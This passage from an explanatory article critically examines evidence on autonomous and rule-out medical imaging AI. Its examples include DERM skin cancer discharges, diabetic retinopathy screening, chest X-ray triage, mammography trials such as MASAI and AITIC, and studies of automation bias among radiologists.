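| 2.5% | 80% | 60% | 99.2% |

The tests in the first two rows are equally accurate, so the gap between 99.8% and 98.9% comes entirely from the difference in prevalence. The test in the last row misses one melanoma in five and still scores above 98.9%. Unless the analysts adjusted for prevalence, the comparison cannot show that DERM is better than a dermatologist at ruling out melanoma. DERM's 97% sensitivity, measured on 1,889 melanomas, is much better evidence for it.

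### What happened when nobody checked the discharges

At a congress in Vienna that ended on 3 October 2026, Lucy Thomas, first author of the Birmingham and West Suffolk evaluation, presented results from two hospital sites where the software discharged patients without review by a clinician. HealthDay (2026) reports that the autonomous pathway managed 8,391 patients and that 86% consented to a decision by software. DERM marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, it discharged 31% and 25%. Dermatologists looking at photographs discharged a further 24% and 25%.

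If those percentages apply to all 8,391 patients, the software sent home between 2,100 and 2,600 people. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma, according to the company's own figures from McLauchlan and colleagues. At those rates, about 10 to 13 of the people sent home would have had skin cancer, including two or three with melanoma.

Thomas and her colleagues compared the pathway with face-to-face clinics and with dermatologists working from photographs, with or without the software's help. They reported that false negatives were rare and that they had identified no adverse outcomes within the "available follow-up". HealthDay does not report how long that was. If autonomous discharge began in December 2024, no patient can have had more than about 22 months of follow-up, and the most recent patients will have had far less. A basal cell carcinoma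 can grow slowly for years before it causes problems. The absence of identified harm so far is therefore reassuring evidence that the software has not missed large numbers of fast-growing cancers, but it is little evidence about the dozen or so missed cancers, mostly slower-growing, that the company's figures predict.

Missed cancers are harder to count in this design than in the earlier evaluations. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, someone checked each discharge within 48 hours. On the autonomous pathway, a missed cancer is found mainly if the patient returns or another doctor finds it. Having a person review a random sample of discharges, and inviting those patients for a repeat photograph six or 12 months later, would give a better estimate of misses and keep most of the time saved.

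Funding was more mixed than before, with La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paying for part of the study. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* lists Thomas as a member of the company's clinical advisory board.

Biopsies fell from 43% of patients in face-to-face clinics to 26–29%, but most of the drop probably came from replacing the clinic visit with a photograph, not from the software. In the company's own pilot figures, dermatologists who worked from photographs without AI ordered biopsies for 27% of patients. Routine follow-up is a fairer comparison. It fell from 27% when dermatologists reviewed photographs to 12% on the autonomous pathway.

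The same caution applies to the estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, a 62% gain in capacity, because it also compares the pathway with face-to-face care. The company allows 20 minutes for a face-to-face appointment and ten for reviewing photographs, so a hospital that already uses photographs would gain less.

Saving consultants' time does not always shorten waiting times either. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) followed 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI triage system for skin lesions. Across the trusts as a whole, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis did not consistently fall. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Skin Analytics (2026) cites modelling for the South East in which discharges free an estimated 13,500 consultant hours a year, and the region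 could check within months whether its waiting times fall.

### Eye screening and images the software cannot grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before sight gets worse. People with diabetes therefore have their retinas photographed regularly, even if they see well. With an autonomous system, staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in 2018, refers anyone with more than mild retinopathy and recommends that the others be screened again in 12 months.

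*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an AI system for diabetic eye disease on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, measured against an independent centre's grading of more detailed images. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. The trial measured accuracy at a single visit, so it could not show what later happened to people with a negative result.

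Scotland's national screening programme uses software more cautiously. The software separates photographs with no sign of disease from those that need a human grader, an approach known as rule-out.

Repeat screening gives the software another chance to detect diabetic eye disease it has missed. A patient with undetected retinopathy should have another photograph taken at her next appointment, whereas DERM's discharge ends a skin cancer referral and leaves the patient to watch the mole herself. If the software missed 13% of retinopathy cases each year and each year's result were independent, it would miss fewer than 2% twice in a row. In practice, if the software misses disease in an unusual-looking eye once, it will probably do so again, although worsening disease should become easier to see.

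Autonomous eye screening also needs a rule for ungradable images, which are too dark, blurred or obstructed for the software to assess. Cataracts and bleeding inside the eye can make images ungradable, and both are more common in people with diabetes, so patients with ungradable images may have more eye disease than average. With IDx-DR, staff retake the photographs, widen the pupils with eye drops if necessary, and refer the patient if the images are still ungradable. In the 2018 trial, the system could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

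Leaving ungradable images out of the analysis understates the burden of using software to decide which patients to discharge. In a hypothetical clinic that photographs 10,000 people, 500 have retinopathy serious enough to refer. Images are ungradable for 1,000 people, including 80 of those 500. Among the other 9,000, the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Gradable images only | Everyone, ungradable referred |
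|---|---:|---:|
| People referred | 1,236 | 2,236 |
| Cases missed | 42 | 42 |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 81.3% |

Referring every ungradable patient is safe if they attend, but it nearly doubles the number of people going to the eye clinic. A manager under pressure might instead ask them to come back next year. If none of the 80 ungradable patients with disease then saw a specialist, the number of missed cases would rise from 42 to 122. Programmes should therefore publish their sensitivity alongside the share of people who got no result and how they handled those people.

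### Three eye diseases when AI-negative images go unread

In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied a rule-out system for diabetic retinopathy, retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein that usually causes obvious bleeding) and age-related macular degeneration (which damages the centre of vision). At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, the Korean company that makes the software.

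Park and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the images the software called negative. They used 6,904 photographs from a Seoul hospital, which three retina specialists had each graded without seeing the software's output. In the simulation, an image counted as positive only if both the software and the specialist called it positive. The researchers judged each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed.

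This arrangement cannot find a case that the specialist missed. At best it preserves her sensitivity, and it can only raise her specificity, because the software removes some of her false alarms and adds none. The important result is how many of her correctly identified cases the software also removes.

| | Diabetic retinopathy | Vein occlusion | Macular degeneration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialists' average sensitivity alone | 91.7% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
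| With AI-negative images unread | 88.4% | 98.1% | 84.5% |
| Images still read | 7–8% | 12% | 14–17% |
| Images all three called positive | 417 | 305 | 552 |
| AI-negative among those | 15 | 0 | 8 |

The last two rows follow from the published percentages. A specialist gets credit for finding a case only when both of her colleagues agree with her, so all three specialists' results are based on the same 417 images of retinopathy. Park and colleagues report a significant fall in sensitivity for each specialist, but the same 15 images account for all three falls, so they are weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

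The software's thresholds were set to reach 99% sensitivity on an earlier set of images. At that rate it should have missed about four of the 417 retinopathy images, but it missed 15, so the retinopathy threshold did not work as well at this hospital. The software came closer to 99% for macular degeneration and missed no images with vein occlusion. Vein occlusion also seems to be the easiest of the three to recognise, since the two reference specialists disagreed about it in at most 0.6% of images, compared with up to 2.3% for retinopathy and 11.6% for macular degeneration.

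Park and colleagues repeated the simulation with lower thresholds that aimed for 99.5%. For retinopathy, the loss of sensitivity shrank from about three percentage points to one, recovering roughly ten of the 15 missed images. The share of images that someone had to read rose by only about one point, or some 70 images, which is about seven extra readings for each recovered case. For macular degeneration, the lower thresholds raised that share by four or five points, or around 250–300 images, but recovered very little. For vein occlusion, there was no loss of sensitivity to recover.

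The most likely explanation is that missed retinopathy often scored just below the threshold, while missed macular degeneration scored far below it. Park and colleagues examined 12 images that the software had called negative for all three diseases, and five showed retinopathy. Three of those were moderate cases, which can have faint signs that a slightly lower threshold can catch. The other two were advanced or already treated with a laser, and may not have resembled the examples the software learned from.

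Seven of the 12 images were labelled as macular degeneration, and most of these looked unusual. Three showed patches of damage from severe short-sightedness, and another had heavy scarring. Software trained on typical macular degeneration may give such eyes a very low score, so lowering the threshold slightly would still miss them. The images just below the threshold probably include many healthy older eyes, since early macular degeneration looks much like normal ageing. Lowering the threshold would therefore add a lot of reading but find few more cases. Twelve images are too few to prove this explanation, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but it fits the small gain and the large extra workload.

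They also suggest that some of these misses were not really the software's errors, because the specialists had no box for "other abnormality" and may have put damage from short-sightedness under the nearest available heading. That is a fair defence of the program's accuracy, but the patient still has retinal damage that a specialist would have noticed, and under this system no specialist opens the image. The same problem arises with glaucoma and other diseases outside the program's three targets, which the simulation did not count.

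Sending an image to a specialist if the software flags any of the three diseases offers some protection, because the specialist may notice a disease the software missed. The software missed retinopathy in 15 images, but only five of these were among the 12 it passed as entirely negative, so it must have flagged the other ten for a different disease. Under this rule, overall sensitivity falls by less than one percentage point, but specialists must read 28–30% of the images.

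For macular degeneration, disagreement between the specialists accounts for far more missed images than the software does. Two specialists agreed that 854 images showed the disease, but the third accepted only 552 of those. Her stricter standard accounts for 302 missed images, and the software accounts for eight. A clinic with graders like her could gain more from agreeing on what counts as early disease than from adjusting a threshold.

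The workload savings are probably too optimistic for a screening programme. Park and colleagues excluded ungradable photographs, and many of the images they dropped because of disagreement were doubtful ones, which software tends to flag. When those doubtful images are included, the share flagged for macular degeneration rises from 14–17% to 19.6%. The photographs also came from a specialist hospital, where patients tend to have more advanced disease than people attending routine diabetic screening.

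## Ruling out normal chest X-rays and mammograms

Most research on rule-out uses simulation, as the Seoul eye study did. Researchers run software on images that radiologists have already reported and count what it would have missed. This puts no patient at risk and can cover hundreds of thousands of old images at little cost. But the radiologists read every image, so a simulation can't show how they would read the rest if the easy ones were removed. Researchers also often treat the radiologist's report as the truth, so anything the radiologist overlooked counts as normal.

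### How many chest X-rays could go unread?

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies with 2.9 million X-rays. The pooled sensitivity for any abnormality was 97.8%. The software ruled out 42.3% of images on average, but the figure ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%.

Much of this range comes from how many X-rays were abnormal in the first place. If p stands for that share, the share of images ruled out is

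Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p.

In a British hospital study, the software recognised 98% of the normal X-rays but ruled out only 15.0% of the total, because 85% of the X-rays were abnormal. In an Indian study, only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal and the software ruled out 99.8% of the total, but it missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033).

The share of X-rays that software rules out also depends on its threshold. In a Korean study of people having health checks, about 89% of the X-rays were normal, but the software used a cautious threshold and ruled out fewer than half of those, or 42.9% of all the X-rays.

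The average is therefore of little use to a hospital trying to predict how much reading the software would save. Vasilev and colleagues call it a weighted average, but 42.3% is the plain mean of the 12 figures in their table, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of images would give about 77%, mostly because of two very large studies. The minimum also looks too high. The table gives 28.0% for one Danish study, but that is the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared. Only 8.5% of all the study's X-rays could have gone unread, by its own counts.

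The reference standard in these studies was mostly radiologists' reports. Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low, yet they conclude that the software is ready for clinical use. They rely heavily on a Moscow study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, which Vasilev also led. In that study, the software classified 54.8% of the images as normal, and about 1 in 1,100 of those was abnormal.

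The Moscow counts include no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays that the software flagged, which would mean that 45% of the preventive X-rays were abnormal. The review's introduction gives the usual share as 1–20%. Perhaps the researchers assumed that every flagged X-ray was abnormal. If so, they did not measure specificity, and the sensitivity of 99.9% is somewhat too high. If 10% of the X-rays were really abnormal, the sensitivity would be about 99.5%, which is still very good.

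The Moscow team estimated that rule-out cut costs by 43.7%. Vasilev and colleagues also describe a safer version in which two programs check each X-ray and a radiologist reads any that either program flags. They expect this to "completely mitigate clinically significant errors", but it could do so only if the two programs never missed the same finding.

### Findings that a radiologist would have reported

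When sensitivity is measured for "any abnormality", a missed old scar counts as much as a missed tumour. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes how Louis Plesner's team in Denmark therefore graded how serious each mistake was. The team took one X-ray from each of 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who could not see the software's output, labelled each image "remarkable" or "unremarkable", and their labels served as the reference standard. One chest radiologist graded every missed finding as critical, clinically significant or insignificant, without knowing whether the software or the original report had missed it.

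When set to catch at least 98% of the remarkable X-rays, the software correctly cleared 24.5% to 52.7% of the 730 unremarkable ones, depending on how strict the threshold was. It made fewer critical misses than the original reports, but its mistakes were more severe on average. Plesner suggests this is probably because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's condition and the software does not. He concludes that software reporting on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

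At the loosest setting, about 410 of the 1,961 X-rays would have gone unread, and about 25 of those (6%) were remarkable.

The comparison of critical misses makes rule-out look safer than it is, because a radiologist would still read the remaining X-rays and overlook some findings. Rule-out adds harm when the software removes an image on which a radiologist would have reported a finding. One 67-year-old woman in the study had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The original report mentioned it and she was referred for a CT scan, but the software missed it at the 98% setting (though not at 99%). Another patient, aged 30, had enlarged lymph nodes that the software flagged but the original report did not mention. Under rule-out, her X-ray would go to a radiologist, who might miss them again.

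Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, came closer to measuring that added harm. They ran a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the software scored X-rays as they came in but did not affect anyone's care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Radiologists also reported most of these as normal, amounting to 18.5% of all the X-rays. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses by the software.

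Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays, but a radiologist would still read four-fifths of the X-rays. Among the 12,422 that could go unread, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital group would have to decide whether catching one significant finding justifies reading about 400 mostly normal X-rays.

The study used the radiologist's report as the reference standard, and language-processing software sorted the reports into normal and abnormal. The researchers excluded 412 disagreements in which the report had been sorted wrongly. Nobody re-examined the roughly 11,700 X-rays that were normal according to both the image-reading software and the report, so the study cannot count findings that both missed. This is a mild form of verification bias. It matters less here than in tuberculosis screening, because patients whose findings the radiologist also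 missed would be no worse off without her reading. Storey and colleagues suggest only that X-rays the software rates normal could wait longer for a radiologist.

ChestLink was cleared in 2022 to report normal X-rays with no reader. Hospitals that use it this way should provide better evidence than any simulation, but their results are hard to find. Vasilev and colleagues include none in their review, and they note that commercial products, including software from ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, lack large studies of autonomous triage in national health systems. A hospital that uses ChestLink could fill much of the gap by auditing its unread X-rays and publishing the results.

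### Could radiologists make up for the cancers lost?

Mammogram studies can use a more reliable reference standard than a radiologist's report, because a biopsy confirms cancer and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent with time. Of the 114,229 mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues scored with Mirai, 864 came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 716 of these women and missed the other 148.

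Bernstein and colleagues use those 148 missed cancers to argue that rule-out need not increase the total number missed. Let L be the number of cancers that radiologists had found among the images the software would now rule out. These are lost. Let M be the number they had missed among the images they would still read. If radiologists with a smaller pile to read caught a share x of those, the change in the number of missed cancers would be

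L − x × M.

The total does not rise if x is at least L / M, the break-even share. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the published counts.

| Mirai threshold | Mammograms unread | Cancers lost (L) | Missed cancers still in the pile (M) | Share radiologists must newly catch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
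| 0.12 | 61% | 93 | 91 | impossible |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | impossible |

Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they now miss among the mammograms they still read, they could leave 36% of all mammograms unread without missing more cancers overall. If they caught 70%, they could leave 53% unread. If they left more than about 60% unread, even catching every cancer in the rest would not make up for the cancers missed in the unread mammograms. The threshold of 0.20, which the Youden index selects, would leave far more than 60% unread.

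Both percentages are hypothetical, and Bernstein and colleagues say that nobody knows the true one. They give reasons to expect an improvement. Radiologists would have fewer images to read, cancer would be more common among those images, and knowing that the software had retained an image might make them look harder. But cancer would be only slightly more common. At a threshold of 0.05, the share of mammograms with cancer rises from 0.76% to 1.1%. That increase alone seems very unlikely to lead radiologists to catch nearly a quarter of the cancers they now miss.

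If radiologists caught no more cancers than before in the mammograms they still read, leaving 36% of mammograms unread would miss 30 of the 716 cancers they had found. It would also spare 2,444 women without cancer a recall, or about 81 for each cancer missed. Fan and colleagues used an American exchange rate of 162 women spared per cancer missed. By that rate, the net benefit to the women would be negative, and the case for rule-out would depend on saving radiologists' time. A threshold of 0.02 looks better, with two cancers missed and 593 women spared, but it removes only 10% of the reading, and two cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

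### When the software and the radiologist make the same mistakes

The number of cancers lost depends on how far the radiologist and the software recognise the same ones. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out this relationship in general. Under rule-out, a woman goes on to further tests only if the software and the radiologist both find her mammogram suspicious. For fixed thresholds, the theory reduces to two sums:

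combined sensitivity = Se(software) × Se(radiologist) + c₁

combined false alarm rate = F(software) × F(radiologist) + c₂

F is the share of healthy women flagged. The covariances c₁ (for women with cancer) and c₂ (for women without it) measure how much more often the two flag the same mammogram than they would by chance.

Rule-out works best when c₁ is high and c₂ is low. A high c₁ means that the software sends the radiologist the cancers she can recognise. A low c₂ means that the software has often already cleared the healthy women she would otherwise suspect of having cancer. Mastrianni and colleagues use copulas, functions that combine two score distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen degree of correlation, to prove that the same holds for whole ROC curves.

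They checked the theory on mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, using a test set of 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a false alarm rate of 23.2%. At one setting, the software had a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 50%. If the software's decisions were unrelated to the radiologists', the combination would find 64.9% of the cancers (0.85 × 0.763) and falsely flag 11.6% of healthy images. The real figures were 69.7% and 11.8%. Sensitivity was about five percentage points higher than predicted because the software and radiologists tended to flag the same cancers. Their decisions on healthy images were almost unrelated, so the false alarm rate was close to the prediction. Compared with radiologists alone, rule-out halved the false alarm rate but lowered sensitivity by almost seven points.

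The theory also explains how software that is worse than a radiologist can help her. With fewer false alarms, she can recall women whose images look only slightly suspicious, and so make up for some of the cancers the software misses. In the Emory models, at the strictest software setting, the radiologist and software together did better than the radiologist alone when her false alarm rate was below about 15%.

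The calculations for the Emory images assume that radiologists keep the same personal threshold after the software removes the easy images. Mastrianni and colleagues call this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when disease becomes more common. Such a change may explain the extra detection in the Bernstein framework. If so, radiologists would also recall more healthy women, because they would be using a lower threshold. Agreement about cancers also has a drawback, because a radiologist and a program that recognise the same cancers will tend to miss the same ones, and rule-out doesn't help women with those missed cancers.

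### Training software to dismiss images safely

Developers usually train a program to classify as many images correctly as possible and choose the threshold afterwards. In rule-out, the most serious errors come from the few cancers with the lowest scores. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) build the dismissal decision into the training.

After each pass through the training images, their method scores a separate set of images and finds the highest threshold at which cancer is acceptably rare below it. (The upper 95% confidence limit for the share of dismissed images with cancer must not exceed 1%.) During the next pass, the program receives a penalty for every cancer image whose score s is below that threshold, τ, or less than 0.10 above it:

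penalty = max(0, τ + 0.10 − s).

The penalty raises the scores of cancers, moving them away from the range in which no human would read the image. Because this changes the scores, the method then recalculates the threshold.

Shafie and colleagues tested this on 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador. Diagnostic tests confirmed the cancers, and at least two years of follow-up confirmed the normal cases. With thresholds chosen to catch 98% of cancers, the new method ruled out 19.7% of cases and the best alternative ruled out 15.5%, while ordinary training did not reach the 98% target. On a larger set of American and Australian mammograms, the new method ruled out 14.3% of cases, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. Its area under the ROC curve on that set was slightly lower than that of the alternatives, which shows that this common measure is a poor guide to performance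 at the low end of the scores.

Each result comes with what Shafie and colleagues call a certificate, an upper limit on how common cancer is among the dismissed cases. The lowest limit, at 99% confidence, is 0.70%, well below the 2.5% of cases in the Newfoundland data that had cancer. But this limit would be almost worthless in ordinary screening. Only 0.76% of the mammograms in the Bernstein data came from women with cancer, so dismissing women at random would nearly meet it.

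The limit is high largely because the study was small. It corresponds to one cancer among about 950 dismissed cases. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissed women had cancer, the researchers would need about 4,600 dismissed cases with no cancers.

The method also still needs local data. Shafie and colleagues trained the program on the American and Australian images and tested it in Newfoundland. It dismissed 13.0% of cases at the 98% target, but only after they had reset the threshold using a fifth of the Newfoundland cases, a sample that contained 30 cancers.

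### What MASAI and the UK trial tested

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, provides the strongest evidence on AI in breast screening. Its researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

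*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support reduced the number of readings in a trial by 44%, and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. In the final results, there were 1.55 interval cancers (those found between a negative screening and the next one) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial showed that AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, but the 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

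These results allow a rough test of Bernstein's assumption. AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Bernstein and colleagues count a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed within a year, so the 12% fall in interval cancers is a better guide than the 29% rise in detection. If radiologists caught 12% of the missed cancers among the mammograms they read, the break-even point in the Bernstein data would be between 21% and 29% of mammograms unread, well short of 36%, let alone 53%. The comparison is loose, because MASAI followed women for two years and used reading by two radiologists as its standard, but no randomised trial provides a better figure.

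MASAI did not test rule-out, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. That radiologist may well have found cancers that the software scored low. In Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The other 12.9% scored between 1 and 9, the range in which MASAI used a single radiologist. A rule-out programme would set its threshold lower than 9 and miss fewer of these cancers, but no radiologist would read the mammograms below the threshold to find the rest.

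The UK trial used old mammograms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's original decision with the output of software made by Google, where several of the researchers work. Working in pairs, 22 readers then settled the disagreements, a process called arbitration.

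With AI as the second reader, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity was 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. Sensitivity is low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed over 39 months, including many that may not have been visible at the time. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Since an arbitration takes about five times as long as one reading, Warren and colleagues estimated that reading time fell by about 40% for the women whose images the software could assess.

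The arbitration results are evidence against the idea that readers will catch more of the cancers that software retains. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers. After arbitration, only 12 were still flagged, compared with eight when both readers were human. The gain was four of the 128 cancers that two human readers had missed, or 3%. Warren and colleagues examined 84 cancers of all kinds that the software had flagged and the readers had dismissed. In 36 of them, the software had marked the wrong place, which gave the readers little help in finding the cancer.

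Senior readers did better with a similar prompt in the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. They re-read 1,345 mammograms that the software had flagged and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. But this was an extra reading of selected images, and shortening a radiologist's worklist does not add one. Bernstein and colleagues propose testing the effect directly by having the same radiologists read mammograms without AI and then again at several rule-out thresholds. Until someone does this, a programme would be unwise to count on more than a small gain.

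Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) point out in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* that a radiologist remained accountable throughout both MASAI and the UK study, and that neither study supports fully autonomous reporting. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, so he has no obvious motive to understate what it can do. Both studies support using software to replace one of two readers, but neither shows what happens when software replaces the only reader.

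The Spanish AITIC trial has come closest to testing that. For 31,301 women in Córdoba, researchers compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which software excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists double-read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy excluded about two-thirds of mammograms and still raised cancer detection by 15%. This is the best evidence so far that closer reading of the remaining mammograms can outweigh the loss. But recalls also rose by almost 15%, and, as in MASAI, the increase in cancers detected may not mean an equal drop in cancers missed.

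Every woman in AITIC also had the standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. If the software excluded a mammogram with a visible cancer, two radiologists could still find it. That was the right way to protect the women, but it means that none of their mammograms were read only by software.

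## Automation bias when a reader checks the software

A common safeguard for automated triage is to have a reader check the software's decisions. This protects patients to the extent that the reader catches cases the software missed, but she may catch fewer of them if she sees the software's result.

### What counts as automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead a reader to make an omission error, overlooking disease because the software did not flag it, or a commission error, accepting the software's false alarm.

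When a reader makes the same mistake as the software, it counts as automation bias only if she would have read the image correctly on her own. Readers also make mistakes without software, so to measure the bias, researchers need to know how the same readers do on the same images without the software's result.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it concerns how carefully a person monitors a system rather than how she responds to a particular result. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

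Following the software can also be sensible. If it is right on 95 of 100 images and the reader is right on 80, following it every time cuts her errors from 20 to five. Her reliance is justified, but she provides no safety check because she repeats all five of the software's errors. It is better if she uses the software's output as a reason to look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their mammogram assessments (BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks). Some did so because the software marked a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the software more than their own first judgement.

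Loss of skill takes longer to develop than automation bias and lasts longer. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people whose abilities have weakened by the time they have to take over from an automated system. Switching the software off distinguishes the two problems, because it restores a biased reader's usual accuracy but does not restore lost skill.

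Omission errors matter most for an automated gate because they leave ill people untested. They may also be more common than commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. Participants made more omission than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant only when the task was simple and they were interrupted.

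### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

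| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, and its accuracy still fell by almost half. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch calls this surprising.

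The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influence radiologists, but the table can't show how much harm the wrong ones did, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram and their unaided accuracy is unknown. If an inexperienced radiologist would have read half the mammograms correctly unaided, correct suggestions raised her accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about as much. An error of one category also counts as much as a larger one, even if it would not change whether the woman is recalled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

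Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without the software. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without it, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

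### The cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the more dangerous error. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with software from Lunit that marked suspicious areas. The set contained 40 cancers, of which the software had flagged 26 and missed 14.

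On those 14 cancers, all of which the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 when working alone and five or six when she could see the software's result. Neither percentage is the readers' sensitivity for breast cancer in general.

The effect on all cancers would be much smaller. If software misses ten of every 100 cancers, a fall of 32 percentage points in detection among those ten means readers miss about three more cancers. They could make up the loss by finding about 4% more of the other 90. The result therefore does not contradict *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.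 This saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but it is a bad way to find a cancer elsewhere.

The readers did not simply obey the software. The set also included 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged. The median reader cleared three of these without the software and five or six with it. She therefore recalled fewer women in both groups, whether or not the recall would have been right. A general reluctance to recall in the second round would produce the same pattern, and the design cannot exclude this because every reader used the software second.

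Low scores beside the marks may also have reassured the readers that the marked areas were probably harmless. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman when they worked alone, but only two did when they saw the marks.

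The eye-tracking results are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. On mammograms with missed cancers, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about one pause in a 30-second reading. The average pause also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) report the shorter pauses for false alarms, whereas AuntMinnie reports them for missed cancers. Such small changes are unlikely to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

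### Radiologists who rejected correct warnings

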